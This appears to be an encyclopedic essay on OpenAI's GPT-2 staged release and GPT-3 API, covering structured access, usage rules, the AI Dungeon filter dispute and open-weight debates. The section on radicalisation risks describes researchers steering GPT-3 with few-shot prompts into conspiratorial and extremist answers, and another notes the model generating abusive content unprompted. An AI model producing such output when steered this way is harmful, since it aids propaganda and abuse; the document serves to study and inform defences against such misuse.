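# Tom Simonite's 2020 reporting on GPT-3: the commercial API and machine-written text

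## The two articles and the cautious release of GPT-2

GPT-3 is a text-generating program that the San Francisco artificial intelligence (AI) company OpenAI introduced in mid-2020. Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, judged it the AI news event of that year by column inches. Tom Simonite covered it as a senior writer on AI at the technology magazine WIRED. He later became a senior editor there, and in June 2024 The Washington Post announced that it had hired him to edit its coverage of technology companies, according to *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor* (Roush, 2024).

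Simonite published two articles on GPT-3 that summer. "OpenAI's Text Generator Is Going Commercial" appeared in June 2020 and covered OpenAI's move into selling its technology. In *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, Vanian (2020) reported for Fortune that the company introduced its first commercial product, a language tool for software developers, on 11 June. Simonite's second article, "Did a Person Write This Headline, or a Machine?", followed on 22 July. Dale lists it with its standfirst, which presents GPT-3 as a sign of how far the field had come and still had to go. The account below relies on independent sources for the same events, not on the text of either article.

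### Weights and APIs

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To generate text, it estimates how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue or answer. During training, the program improves its predictions by adjusting a very large set of numbers called parameters. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. GPT-3 has 175 billion, and its predecessor, GPT-2, has 1.5 billion.

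A model's weights are its learned parameters, which are stored in a file. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's help, alter it and pass it on, and the developer has no practical way to recall it. One common alteration is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on texts one chooses. A developer that wants to keep control can instead offer an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send prompts and receive text while the model stays on the developer's computers. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, partly to keep control. A year earlier, with GPT-2, it had to decide whether to publish the weights at all.

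### What OpenAI feared

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes how the company trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, found by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had voted up. GPT-2 could translate, summarise and answer questions to some degree without being trained specifically for those tasks, because web text contains many examples of them.

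OpenAI's researchers got a reasonable passage from GPT-2 about half the time on subjects that come up often online, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and its output sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. Still, the best samples stayed coherent for a page or more, which was new.

OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could foresee: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). People were already doing all four by hand. OpenAI worried that a model would make them cheap, and that fine-tuning would let a user steer the output. Its researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews for a chosen star rating and product category.

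OpenAI published a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It described the decision as an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged from the start that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped that fewer organisations would have the model at first and that the field would have more time to discuss the consequences.

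In May 2019 the company named its policy "staged release," meaning it would publish successively larger versions of the model, with time between them to study the effects.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version published | What OpenAI did with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with research partners |
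| August | 774 million | Kept the full model for partners' research |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Nothing left to withhold: full weights and code published |

(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.)

At each step, OpenAI weighed the likely harm against what others could already do. It judged the May version riskier than the February one, but thought that many groups could by then train something similar. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) confirms the date of the last step, for which OpenAI gave two main reasons. Publishing the weights would help researchers who were building tools to detect the model's output, and readers in a Cornell University survey had found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already released.

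### What the monitoring found

OpenAI used the intervals between releases to look for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by OpenAI staff and co-authors, sorts potential malicious actors into three tiers. The lowest tier consists of people with little skill and few resources who act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier consists of people with moderate programming ability who could build a malicious product, such as a tool for producing web spam. The top tier consists of advanced persistent threats, a security term for highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, some of them backed by a state.

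OpenAI staff monitored online communities where people tend to organise disinformation and abuse. They found no direct misuse of GPT-2 in publicly accessible forums, but they did find people discussing it, which they attributed to the press attention around the model's launch. These people did not appear to have the means to do it. In November OpenAI reported that it still had no strong evidence of misuse, though some people had discussed using the model for spam and phishing.

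How much this shows depends on the tier. Amateurs and small-time spammers discuss their plans in the open, so their silence is some evidence that they had none. State-backed groups do not, and OpenAI's staff acknowledged that they could say much less about those. The full model was also unavailable to the public for most of the nine months, so OpenAI could learn little from the monitoring about what people would do with it.

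Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of the outside partners that tested GPT-2, fine-tuned the model on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and obtained synthetic propaganda for each. GPT-2 could therefore be misused, whether or not anyone had yet done so.

### Two students and $50,000 of computing

Withholding a model works only until others can build it. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. But six months after GPT-2's announcement, no one had yet published a model of its full size. The AI company Hugging Face had chosen not to release the large version, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also chosen to hold back the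 large versions of their own model, Grover.

It ended later that month, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, put the weights of their 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 online. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, explains how they built it. They took the published code for Grover and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. OpenAI had not released its dataset, so they rebuilt it from the description. They collected the pages behind Reddit links with more than three up-votes, kept the English text, and removed near-duplicates and very short documents. They also removed Wikipedia, because several standard tests draw on it. On most test datasets the copy predicted text about as well as the original.

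Gokaslan and colleagues put the cost of the training run at about $50,000 at cloud-computing prices, and Google supplied the computing through a research programme. A slower run on cheaper machines would have cost less. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being difficult, and that if two newcomers could manage it, many interested parties could too. Their second argument for publishing was that large language models were the best available tool for spotting text from similar models.

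The reconstructed dataset remained in use after the dispute. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* reported about 1.2 million downloads in one month, the most of any of the 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face's site. The cost of training a model that matches GPT-2 has fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a note reproduced by Willison (2026), reported training a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests in about three hours, for about $73. He puts the cost of training the original at $43,000.

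Another replication shows how low the barrier to building such a model was, and how hard it was to verify that a copy matched the original. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate without funding, described how he had trained a model the same size as OpenAI's and announced that he would release it. He changed his mind after talking with other researchers. In a follow-up, *Addendum*, he conceded that the model was not identical to OpenAI's and that his measurements were unreliable, partly because he had let training data leak into the test data.

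OpenAI accepted the general point. Its paper *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* rejects "security through obscurity" as a future release strategy because motivated actors can reproduce results that their discoverers withhold. The company's November announcement repeats the concession.

### The case for publishing and the case for withholding

Two essays in The Gradient, an online AI magazine, set out the disagreement in the first months, before anyone knew how attempts to replicate GPT-2 would turn out.

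Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as chemical weapons, and deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Zhang argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin's doctored photographs deceived a public that trusted photographs, whereas thirty years of Photoshop had done little damage because everyone had heard of it. Zhang therefore favoured publicity over secrecy for GPT-2.

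Zhang also doubted that the model was good enough to be dangerous. OpenAI's showpiece, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, gave the animals a single horn and then four within two sentences. He saw a larger risk in OpenAI's secrecy, which other laboratories might copy. Researchers would then lose the habit of building on and checking one another's work. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

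Eric Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that the comparison with Photoshop fails because photographs mostly support what people tell each other in words, while text is what they tell each other. Zelikman worried less about fake news stories than about astroturfing, the manufacture of apparent public support. Someone had once flooded a US regulator with comments against net neutrality, and the fraud was discovered because the comments followed nearly the same template. A language model could write thousands of different short comments. None would need to stay coherent for a page, so errors like the four-horned unicorn were irrelevant to this risk.

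He also thought critics understated the technical advance. In one test, LAMBADA, a model must predict a word that depends on a long stretch of earlier text. Researchers score it by perplexity. If a model gives the correct words the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among ten equally likely words. GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with a previous best of 99. People score between 1 and 2.

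The two essays disagree about what awareness can do. A reader who knows that photographs can mislead may ask for other evidence about a particular photograph, but one who knows that a machine wrote some of the comments in a forum still cannot tell which, and may end up distrusting all of them. Zelikman considered the possible defences (verified identities, closed circles of trusted contacts, a minimum length for posts) and found that each would take away something people value about the internet. This is a weakness in Zhang's argument, because general scepticism protects people from being fooled but does not restore a forum where they can see what others think.

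The two articles hardly differed on replication. Zelikman expected a copy within months and conceded that the governments and corporations with most to gain could pay for their own, so his case for withholding the model did not depend on keeping it from them. He wanted to give lawmakers time and to let researchers practise such decisions on a model whose release would not be a catastrophe. The Brown replication later hurt the first aim much more than the second.

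Opinion in the field was also divided by late August, when MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected reactions. Cohen argued that withholding the model delayed work on countermeasures more than it delayed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in a staged release because the model was so easy to copy, but she saw some value in the precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute had staged its own release, approved of the process but questioned the fanfare. Dale reported that others had suspected a publicity stunt from the beginning. Dale could not say whether publicity had played a part, but judged from later interviews with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was serious about responsible release.

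### The 2025 dispute over what the caution was for

In 2025, six years after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI revisited its caution over the model in a statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across all kinds of mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to rehearse, by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI says this was its approach to GPT-2. It now expects steady progress, in which the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from how people use it. It calls this iterative deployment.

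Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and helped write the May 2019 update on GPT-2, objected within days, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, so Brundage considered it an early case of iterative deployment, not a contrast to it. He said "none" of that approach had depended on expecting a sudden AGI.

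The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account. The February announcement justifies the decision by citing concerns about deceptive, biased and abusive text at scale. The May update lists what OpenAI considered before publishing the next version, including ease of use, likely replication and evidence of misuse. Neither cites a sudden jump. But Brundage's account simplifies the beginning. In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and the plan to publish in stages came in May.

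Some evidence also supports OpenAI's 2025 version. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that a field hoping to build AGI would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating them. So rehearsal was one motive for the cautious release. But a rehearsal makes just as much sense for someone who expects AGI to come gradually, and Brundage's denial concerned the sudden jump.

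OpenAI seems to have changed the passage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version in which the company "didn't release" GPT-2, but the text on OpenAI's site reads "initially didn't release". With the added word, OpenAI concedes that it withheld the full model only temporarily, which matters to Brundage's case. The full model was public within nine months.

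Brundage's larger worry was the burden of proof. He argued that if the company treats its past caution as an embarrassment, people who raise concerns will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acts. Clark had moved some way in the other direction by 2024, when he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still stood by the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor the technology more systematically.

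Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that learning from each release works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. But GPT-3 was a large change from GPT-2, with more than a hundred times as many parameters.

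## OpenAI's case for selling GPT-3 through an API

OpenAI withheld all of GPT-3's weights instead of repeating the staged release. On 11 June 2020, about two weeks after the research paper came out, it opened an API. The launch post, *OpenAI API* (OpenAI, 2020), described a "text in, text out" interface that customers could try on almost any task in English. The API launched as a private beta, a trial for selected users. The first customers were invited, according to Bloomberg's *Trillions of Words Analyzed, OpenAI Sets Loose AI Language Colossus*, and anyone else had to apply. Tech Monitor reported that the trial would be free for two months and that OpenAI had not decided what to charge afterwards.

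### Setting a task by example

Most AI products of the time did one job, but a customer of the API could choose the job by writing a few examples of it in the prompt and leaving the last one unfinished. GPT-3 would then continue the pattern, because text that fit the pattern was most likely to come next. This didn't change the model's parameters, so the same model could do a different job for the next customer.

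Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives a prompt for a chatbot that should answer only questions about mathematics. The prompt contains three sample questions with answers. The first is about the name for the long side of a triangle (the hypotenuse), and the second is about the term for a whole number (an integer). The third is about who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 US presidential election, and the answer is an apology explaining that the chatbot deals only with mathematics. The application adds the user's input and "Answer:" to the prompt, then sends the whole text to the API. If the user has asked for the capital of France, the most likely continuation is another apology, which the application passes on.

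The user never sees the examples. The refusal isn't guaranteed, however, because the model has only one example of it. A question about the winner's margin in that election is partly arithmetic, so the model might either answer or refuse. Developers therefore tried different prompts until one worked well enough.

Examples can also set a tone. In *This is the OpenAI API*, a launch-day post, a user with early access wrote one pompous line for a chatbot playing the god of the internet, and the model's replies stayed in character. Customers who needed more than a prompt could fine-tune the model, as Latitude, the start-up behind the text adventure game AI Dungeon, did with extra science fiction and adventure stories.

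### The first customers

VentureBeat listed the companies that had tried the API before launch: Algolia, Koko, MessageBird, Sapling, Replika, Casetext, Quizlet and Reddit. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, who had tested GPT-2 for extremist propaganda, also had access.

Some of these customers wanted to search or sort existing text. Casetext used the API to improve its search service for legal research. Reddit was exploring whether it could help with content moderation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Algolia, which sells search software, built a product that takes a question in ordinary language and finds the passage in a client's own material that answers it. In March 2021 OpenAI, which was selling the API, published Algolia's own figures for the system's performance on 2.1 million news articles. Precision, the share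 of returned answers that were correct, was at least 91%, and the system answered complex questions four times as often as BERT, an older language model from Google.

Other customers used the API to generate new text, including Quizlet for study materials and MessageBird for customer service. Koko runs an online service where people support one another through emotional difficulties. Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* describes a later use, in which GPT-3 drafted a reply for the human supporter to adapt. Koko found that people rated the resulting replies more highly.

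### Three reasons for keeping the weights

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the models. The first was that sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Altman made the same point to Vanian, citing Walt Disney's line about making money in order to make more movies. VentureBeat reported an estimate of more than $12 million for training GPT-3, while Dale cites $4.6 million for the computing in a single training run. Even the lower figure is about ninety times what the Brown students' copy of GPT-2 cost, so two newcomers with a research grant could not get around OpenAI's decision by making their own copy, as they had with GPT-2.

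The second reason was access. OpenAI argued that only larger companies could have used the weights, because its models were so expensive to run and took so much expertise. GPT-3's size supports this argument. At two bytes each, its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, far more than one graphics processor of the time could hold. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that his company did not have the $10 million it would need to train its own model.

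But this reason for offering an API does not count against publishing the weights too. If OpenAI had done both, other companies could have run GPT-3 for small customers, possibly at a lower price. Only the first and third reasons favour keeping the weights private.

The third reason was to limit misuse. OpenAI wrote that it could not predict what people would do with its models, so it "feels inherently safer" to start with a few users and widen access over time. If an application proved harmful, the company could cut it off. Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that it was better to experiment while the technology could still be controlled, and to apply the lessons as AI became more powerful.

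### What the provider can and cannot control

Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement "structured access", meaning that people can use a model without getting the information they would need to alter or rebuild it. The safety argument depends on what this allows the provider to do.

An API provider can see how people use the model because every prompt passes through its computers. With GPT-2, OpenAI had to search public forums for misuse. If the developer of the mathematics chatbot removed the apology from its prompt and let users ask about anything, the provider could notice. But the provider may also be reading what an application's users typed, and Shevlane lists this loss of privacy among the problems that developers still had to solve.

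The provider can also refuse a customer. If it does not want its model used for medical diagnosis, it can turn away customers who want to diagnose people. It could instead try to remove medicine from the training data, but that would damage many harmless uses. Refusing customers lets the provider distinguish between purposes, which is very hard to do inside the model.

The provider can accept a customer and still set limits. It can filter the output, cap the number of requests or give some users more freedom than others. Caps also make it harder for a customer to collect enough output to train a rival model. The provider can close an account or change the rules after something goes wrong.

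A developer that publishes a model's weights loses nearly all of this, and users can fine-tune away any restraint built into the model. Shevlane argues that publishing only part of the information does not help, because a user who knows enough for the good uses also knows enough for the bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft tried a version of this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it. Shevlane considers the staged release of GPT-2 another imprecise control, since the smaller versions were also worse at harmless tasks.

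An API gives its owner control only over the model it serves. Another laboratory can still offer an equivalent model on looser terms, and the weights are only as secure as the owner's computer systems.

### The rules at launch and in September

OpenAI revised its launch post on 18 September 2020, and its website now carries the revised text. A blog's copy of OpenAI (2020), dated 31 July, preserves the earlier wording. The copy probably matches the launch text, because it includes an admission that the models could cause harm "in ways that we haven't thought of yet", which ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’* quotes in its coverage of the launch. The September version omits that sentence.

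| | Wording before the revision | Wording from 18 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use the API | Users whom OpenAI had vetted individually | Approved customers with approved uses |
| Grounds for ending access | Physical or mental harm to people, including harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation, astroturfing and spam | Physical, emotional or psychological harm, with the same examples; also applications with too few safeguards against misuse by their users |
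| Check before an application went live | None mentioned | Mandatory production review |
| Design features that reduce risk | None listed | A list of constraints |

Launch-day reports by VentureBeat and Tech Monitor confirm that OpenAI prohibited harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing in June. Neither mentions a production review. OpenAI may have been reviewing applications informally by then, but the first firm evidence of a compulsory review is from September.

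In a production review, OpenAI asked whether it supported the proposed use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer would handle misuse, and who the end users would be. It gave particular weight to open-endedness because an application that turns any prompt into large amounts of text lets people whom OpenAI has never vetted use the model's full abilities.

To avoid this, a developer could constrain the application by having a person approve the output, restricting who could use it, filtering or processing the text before showing it, capping the length of prompts and replies, monitoring use, or keeping to one topic, as the mathematics chatbot does. According to Shevlane, OpenAI later considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged the rest, including social media posts, case by case.

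Under the revision, OpenAI focused more on the application than on the customer, and more on checking for misuse in advance than on punishing it. That made sense for a service about to grow, as OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access to the API by 22 September.

### Whether vetting answers the 2019 warning

Seven months before the launch, OpenAI staff and their co-authors had warned about a similar product in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They wrote that language models still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages reliably, and they expected this difficulty to give someone a reason to build "a public-facing API for producing synthetic text at scale". They compared such a service to the DeepFakes app, which made it easy to fake videos, and to LOIC, a program that lets people with no technical skill help flood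 a website with traffic. They called it a substantial threat but could not predict when it would arrive.

OpenAI's API was easy to use. Brockman told Vanian that it required "no machine learning expertise", and Bloomberg's reporter got results by typing into a box. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute told Bloomberg it was ironic that OpenAI had warned that its technology was too dangerous for wide use, then improved it a hundredfold and made it a product.

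In June 2020, however, the public could not use the API. The 2019 warning was about unskilled people, and vetting works best against them. Someone who wants to harass strangers is unlikely to have a plausible business to show a reviewer. A well-funded group could invent one, but it could also hire programmers and had less need of an easy interface. So vetting is a fair answer to the warning as stated, with two gaps. Unskilled people could reach the model through an approved application, which is why an application's open-endedness mattered so much in the reviews. OpenAI also meant the restriction to be temporary. Altman said the company would rather move too slowly than too fast, but he expected the API to become public.

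Price would not keep many of them out. In early September the independent researcher Gwern Branwen posted on Reddit the rates that OpenAI planned to charge from 1 October. OpenAI had sent them to beta users in a message, according to Tech Monitor (2020). They were priced in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, which are often shorter than a word. Synced (2020) and The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain’t cheap* give the details:

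| Plan | Monthly price | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Free | 100,000 tokens or three months, whichever ran out first |
| Create | $100 | 2 million tokens, then 8 cents per extra thousand |
| Build | $400 | 10 million tokens |
| Scale | By agreement | Set for each customer |

A short astroturfing comment might take 50 tokens, so the Create plan would cover about 40,000 of them, not counting the prompts. Dale thought the prices were high enough to exclude all but the keenest independent researchers, though arguably low for access to a model that had cost so much to train. For a small company, paying $100 a month was far cheaper than running GPT-3 on its own, so the prices fit OpenAI's argument about access. OpenAI later lowered them after competitors had entered the market, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds*.

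Dale welcomed OpenAI's rules but doubted that they would stay workable as applications multiplied and the ethical questions became less clear-cut. He expected dilemmas like those Facebook and Twitter face in moderating posts. The number of applications is probably a smaller problem than the ethical questions. At half an hour each, 20,000 reviews would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work, which a company with paying customers can afford. Borderline cases take longer to judge, and approved applications still need monitoring after they go live.

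Dale's example was FitnessAI, an application that already used GPT-3 to answer questions about fitness. He expected OpenAI to reject applications that gave health advice, but asked where fitness ends and health begins. He assumed that FitnessAI filtered out risky questions, but could not see how anyone would ensure that it never gave advice that led to an injury.

OpenAI's rules mainly addressed people who intend harm, such as spammers and harassers, whereas FitnessAI's developers presumably wanted to help. GPT-3 produces likely text, which may be false, and a user who does not already know the answer cannot tell. Dale therefore proposed a stricter rule, that GPT-3 is less suitable for a use the more that use depends on its output being true. He was more comfortable with tools that draft emails or advertisements, because the user can reject a bad draft. OpenAI would have lost customers under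 his rule, and he suspected that its marketing department would not like it.

### The Microsoft licence and the question of motive

On 22 September 2020, four days after revising its rules, OpenAI announced a second way to get GPT-3, a licence for Microsoft. OpenAI (2020), in *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft*, said that Microsoft could use the model in its own products and services and that the API would continue as before. Tech Brew explained in *Microsoft Will Exclusively License OpenAI’s GPT-3 Model* (2020) that the licence was exclusive because other customers had only the API, while Microsoft gained access to the technology behind it.

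Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI had agreed in return to license some of its intellectual property, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft gets exclusive license for OpenAI’s GPT-3 language model*. The exact terms of the new licence were unclear. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether Microsoft's products would go through production review.

It is hard to tell from the API alone whether safety or revenue mattered more to OpenAI, because a company concerned only with misuse or only with sales would have kept the weights private. Decisions where the two motives favor different choices are better evidence.

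The slow launch could suggest that OpenAI was worried about misuse, since a company in a hurry for revenue would not leave thousands of applicants waiting. But a shortage of computing power or an unfinished product would also explain the waiting list. The smaller models are better evidence of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI wrote that "many" of the models behind the API were very large, which implies that some were not. GPT-2's full weights were already public, so publishing any model that was no more capable would have added little risk. OpenAI still kept the whole GPT-3 family behind the API, which is easier to explain by revenue, or by the convenience of a single policy, than by fear of misuse.

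The Microsoft licence also suggests a commercial motive, because the company that got more than the API was OpenAI's largest commercial partner. But it does little to refute the safety argument, since licensing the model to one large, identifiable company with a reputation to protect carries a very different risk from releasing weights that anyone can download. OpenAI was probably motivated by both money and safety. It listed revenue first among its reasons, and Shevlane, who defends the approach, also describes the arrangement as partly commercial.

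OpenAI's commercial interest matters because the company also decided who could use GPT-3. Shevlane discusses the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers whose commercial interests may distort their judgement. One reply is that publishing the weights would not share out that power, because each person would be free to use the model but have no say in how others use it. Another is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access and enforce them. This second reply describes a possible arrangement, whereas in 2020 OpenAI wrote the rules for GPT-3 itself, judged the applications, and earned fees from those it approved.

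## What misuse followed and how access changed

OpenAI prohibited the use of GPT-3 for radicalisation from the start. Three months after the launch, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) of the Middlebury Institute reported how well GPT-3 could serve that purpose. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* compares it with GPT-2, which their centre had examined the year before.

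Fine-tuning GPT-2 on a large collection of manifestos had taken the centre 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer. The resulting model wrote everything like a manifesto, and a model tuned to one ideology could not easily switch to another. GPT-3 needed only a prompt. The researchers gave it a few sample posts or paragraphs, and it continued them in the same style and with the same views.

In one test, the researchers asked GPT-3 about QAnon, a far-right conspiracy theory, without giving it any examples. It answered neutrally and mostly correctly. They then put a few questions with conspiratorial answers at the top of the prompt and asked again, and it answered as a believer would. A customer building the mathematics chatbot would use the same technique. GPT-3 could also extend an extremist forum thread in several voices, and it wrote posts in Russian from English descriptions, though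 with more grammatical mistakes. The researchers printed results from their first or second attempt to avoid showing only the best ones.

McGuffie and Newhouse called OpenAI's safeguards strong. They were more worried about copycat models without safeguards, which they thought extremists could use with little experimentation. Their study therefore supports controlled access, but it did not measure the text's effect on readers. They judged for themselves whether the text would pass in an extremist forum, and recommended surveying readers as a next step.

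### What OpenAI caught

The main account of what people did with GPT-3 in its first two years is OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had stopped "hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse the model for purposes that went well beyond influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). OpenAI had prepared for misleading political content and for malware written with Codex, its code-writing model. It had not expected so much misuse of other kinds, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

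OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. When it let a few customers generate longer texts, it found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, could be the greater risk. Zelikman had made much the same argument about GPT-2 in 2019. The API helped OpenAI find its mistake, since it could run this trial only because it held the weights. But in September 2020 OpenAI had also recommended that developers design their products to cap replies, and that part of the case for the API now looked weak.

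OpenAI was reporting on itself while selling a product. It did not break down the "hundreds" by type or estimate how many people it had missed. Some of its statements are easier to believe because they run against its interest. OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to deal with misuse for which it had no clear policy, and that it had filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have because it first thought of the model as internal research.

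The unexpected findings are probably real too. OpenAI had built its detection around political content and malware, so it is unlikely to have found medical spam merely because it was looking for it. The review is weak evidence that few skilled operators misused the API, because they would have taken care to look like ordinary customers.

### AI Dungeon

OpenAI had been wary of open-ended applications, and Latitude's game AI Dungeon became a test case in 2021. A player types what a character does, and the model writes what happens next. Simonite (2021) covered the affair for WIRED on 7 May in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*.

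That spring Latitude learned that some players were acting out the sexual abuse of children, according to the news site Futurism. TechSpot reported that the model also produced such material on its own, without deliberate attempts by players. OpenAI told Latitude to act at once and said in a statement, "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one."

Latitude agreed with the rule but not the timetable. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company recalled that it could either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence. It believed OpenAI might shut the game down, so in April 2021 it rushed out its own filter without telling the players.

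The filter raised false alarms immediately. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes how it flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player used a swear word. When the same player took the part of a mother, the game would not let her hug her children goodbye before work. Other players posted stories that the filter should have caught but missed.

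Players were angrier about privacy. Latitude's staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, and if a flag looked correct, they might read the player's other stories too. Nick Walton, by then Latitude's chief executive, told Vice that this happened in "very few cases". In the same period, a security researcher found a flaw, unrelated to the filter, that exposed everything players had typed. The researcher estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit. One player, who had used the game to deal with memories of childhood sexual abuse, compared the loss of privacy to finding a hidden camera in the bedroom.

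The episode also hurt Latitude, whose game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, Utah Business reported. In August 2021 the company agreed on a new approach with OpenAI that let players keep playing after they triggered OpenAI's filter, according to Techdirt. In AI Dungeon's current guidebook, the company promises that staff never moderate unpublished stories. Instead, the software generates several possible replies to each input and shows the player one that passes the filter, which checks the model's writing without anyone having to read the player's.

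The API gave OpenAI the power it had promised in 2020 over how customers used its model. OpenAI could not have forced a change to the game's first version, which ran on GPT-2, but it quickly got one once the game used GPT-3. It could not act directly against the players who broke the rule, though. It could only press Latitude, a company of 20 people, whose response affected everyone who played. Much of the harm came from haste. The later design suggests that OpenAI and Latitude could have had most of the protection with much less intrusion if they had taken longer.

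### Open sign-up

OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, letting developers sign up and start at once. OpenAI (2021) said progress on safeguards had made this possible, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter that developers could add to their applications. It still reviewed applications before they went live. VentureBeat reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 by March 2021.

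Developers in Cuba, Iran and Russia still could not get access, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). OpenAI also published a longer list of forbidden content, which covered hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. It banned sexual content because its system could not reliably separate harmful cases from acceptable ones, a task at which Latitude's filter had also failed.

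With open sign-up, OpenAI's safety argument depended on detecting misuse after it happened. An unskilled person with bad intentions could now experiment without first getting past a reviewer. OpenAI believed it had become good enough at detecting misuse, but it published no figures that would let outsiders check. A year later it launched the chatbot ChatGPT, which let the public use its models without going through a developer's app.

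### State-linked hackers and the return of open weights

In 2024 OpenAI responded to a request from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration for views on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI (2024) said it had worked with Microsoft to find state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and had disrupted their operations. It could do this because it held the weights. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without dealing with OpenAI.

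The reasoning is sound as far as detection goes. It is harder to judge how much the hackers lost, because a ban only stops them from using one company's models. GPT-4 was among the best models available when they used it, so they would have had trouble finding another as good. A ban matters less as free models catch up. OpenAI expected this to happen, writing that the abilities of leading models "will eventually proliferate widely". It proposed using the time before then to strengthen defences, for example by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models.

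OpenAI argued that developers of the most expensive models should test them for catastrophic risks regardless of how they planned to release them. It said developers who planned to publish the weights should also test what a malicious user could make the model do by fine-tuning it. OpenAI did not conclude that every model belongs behind an API.

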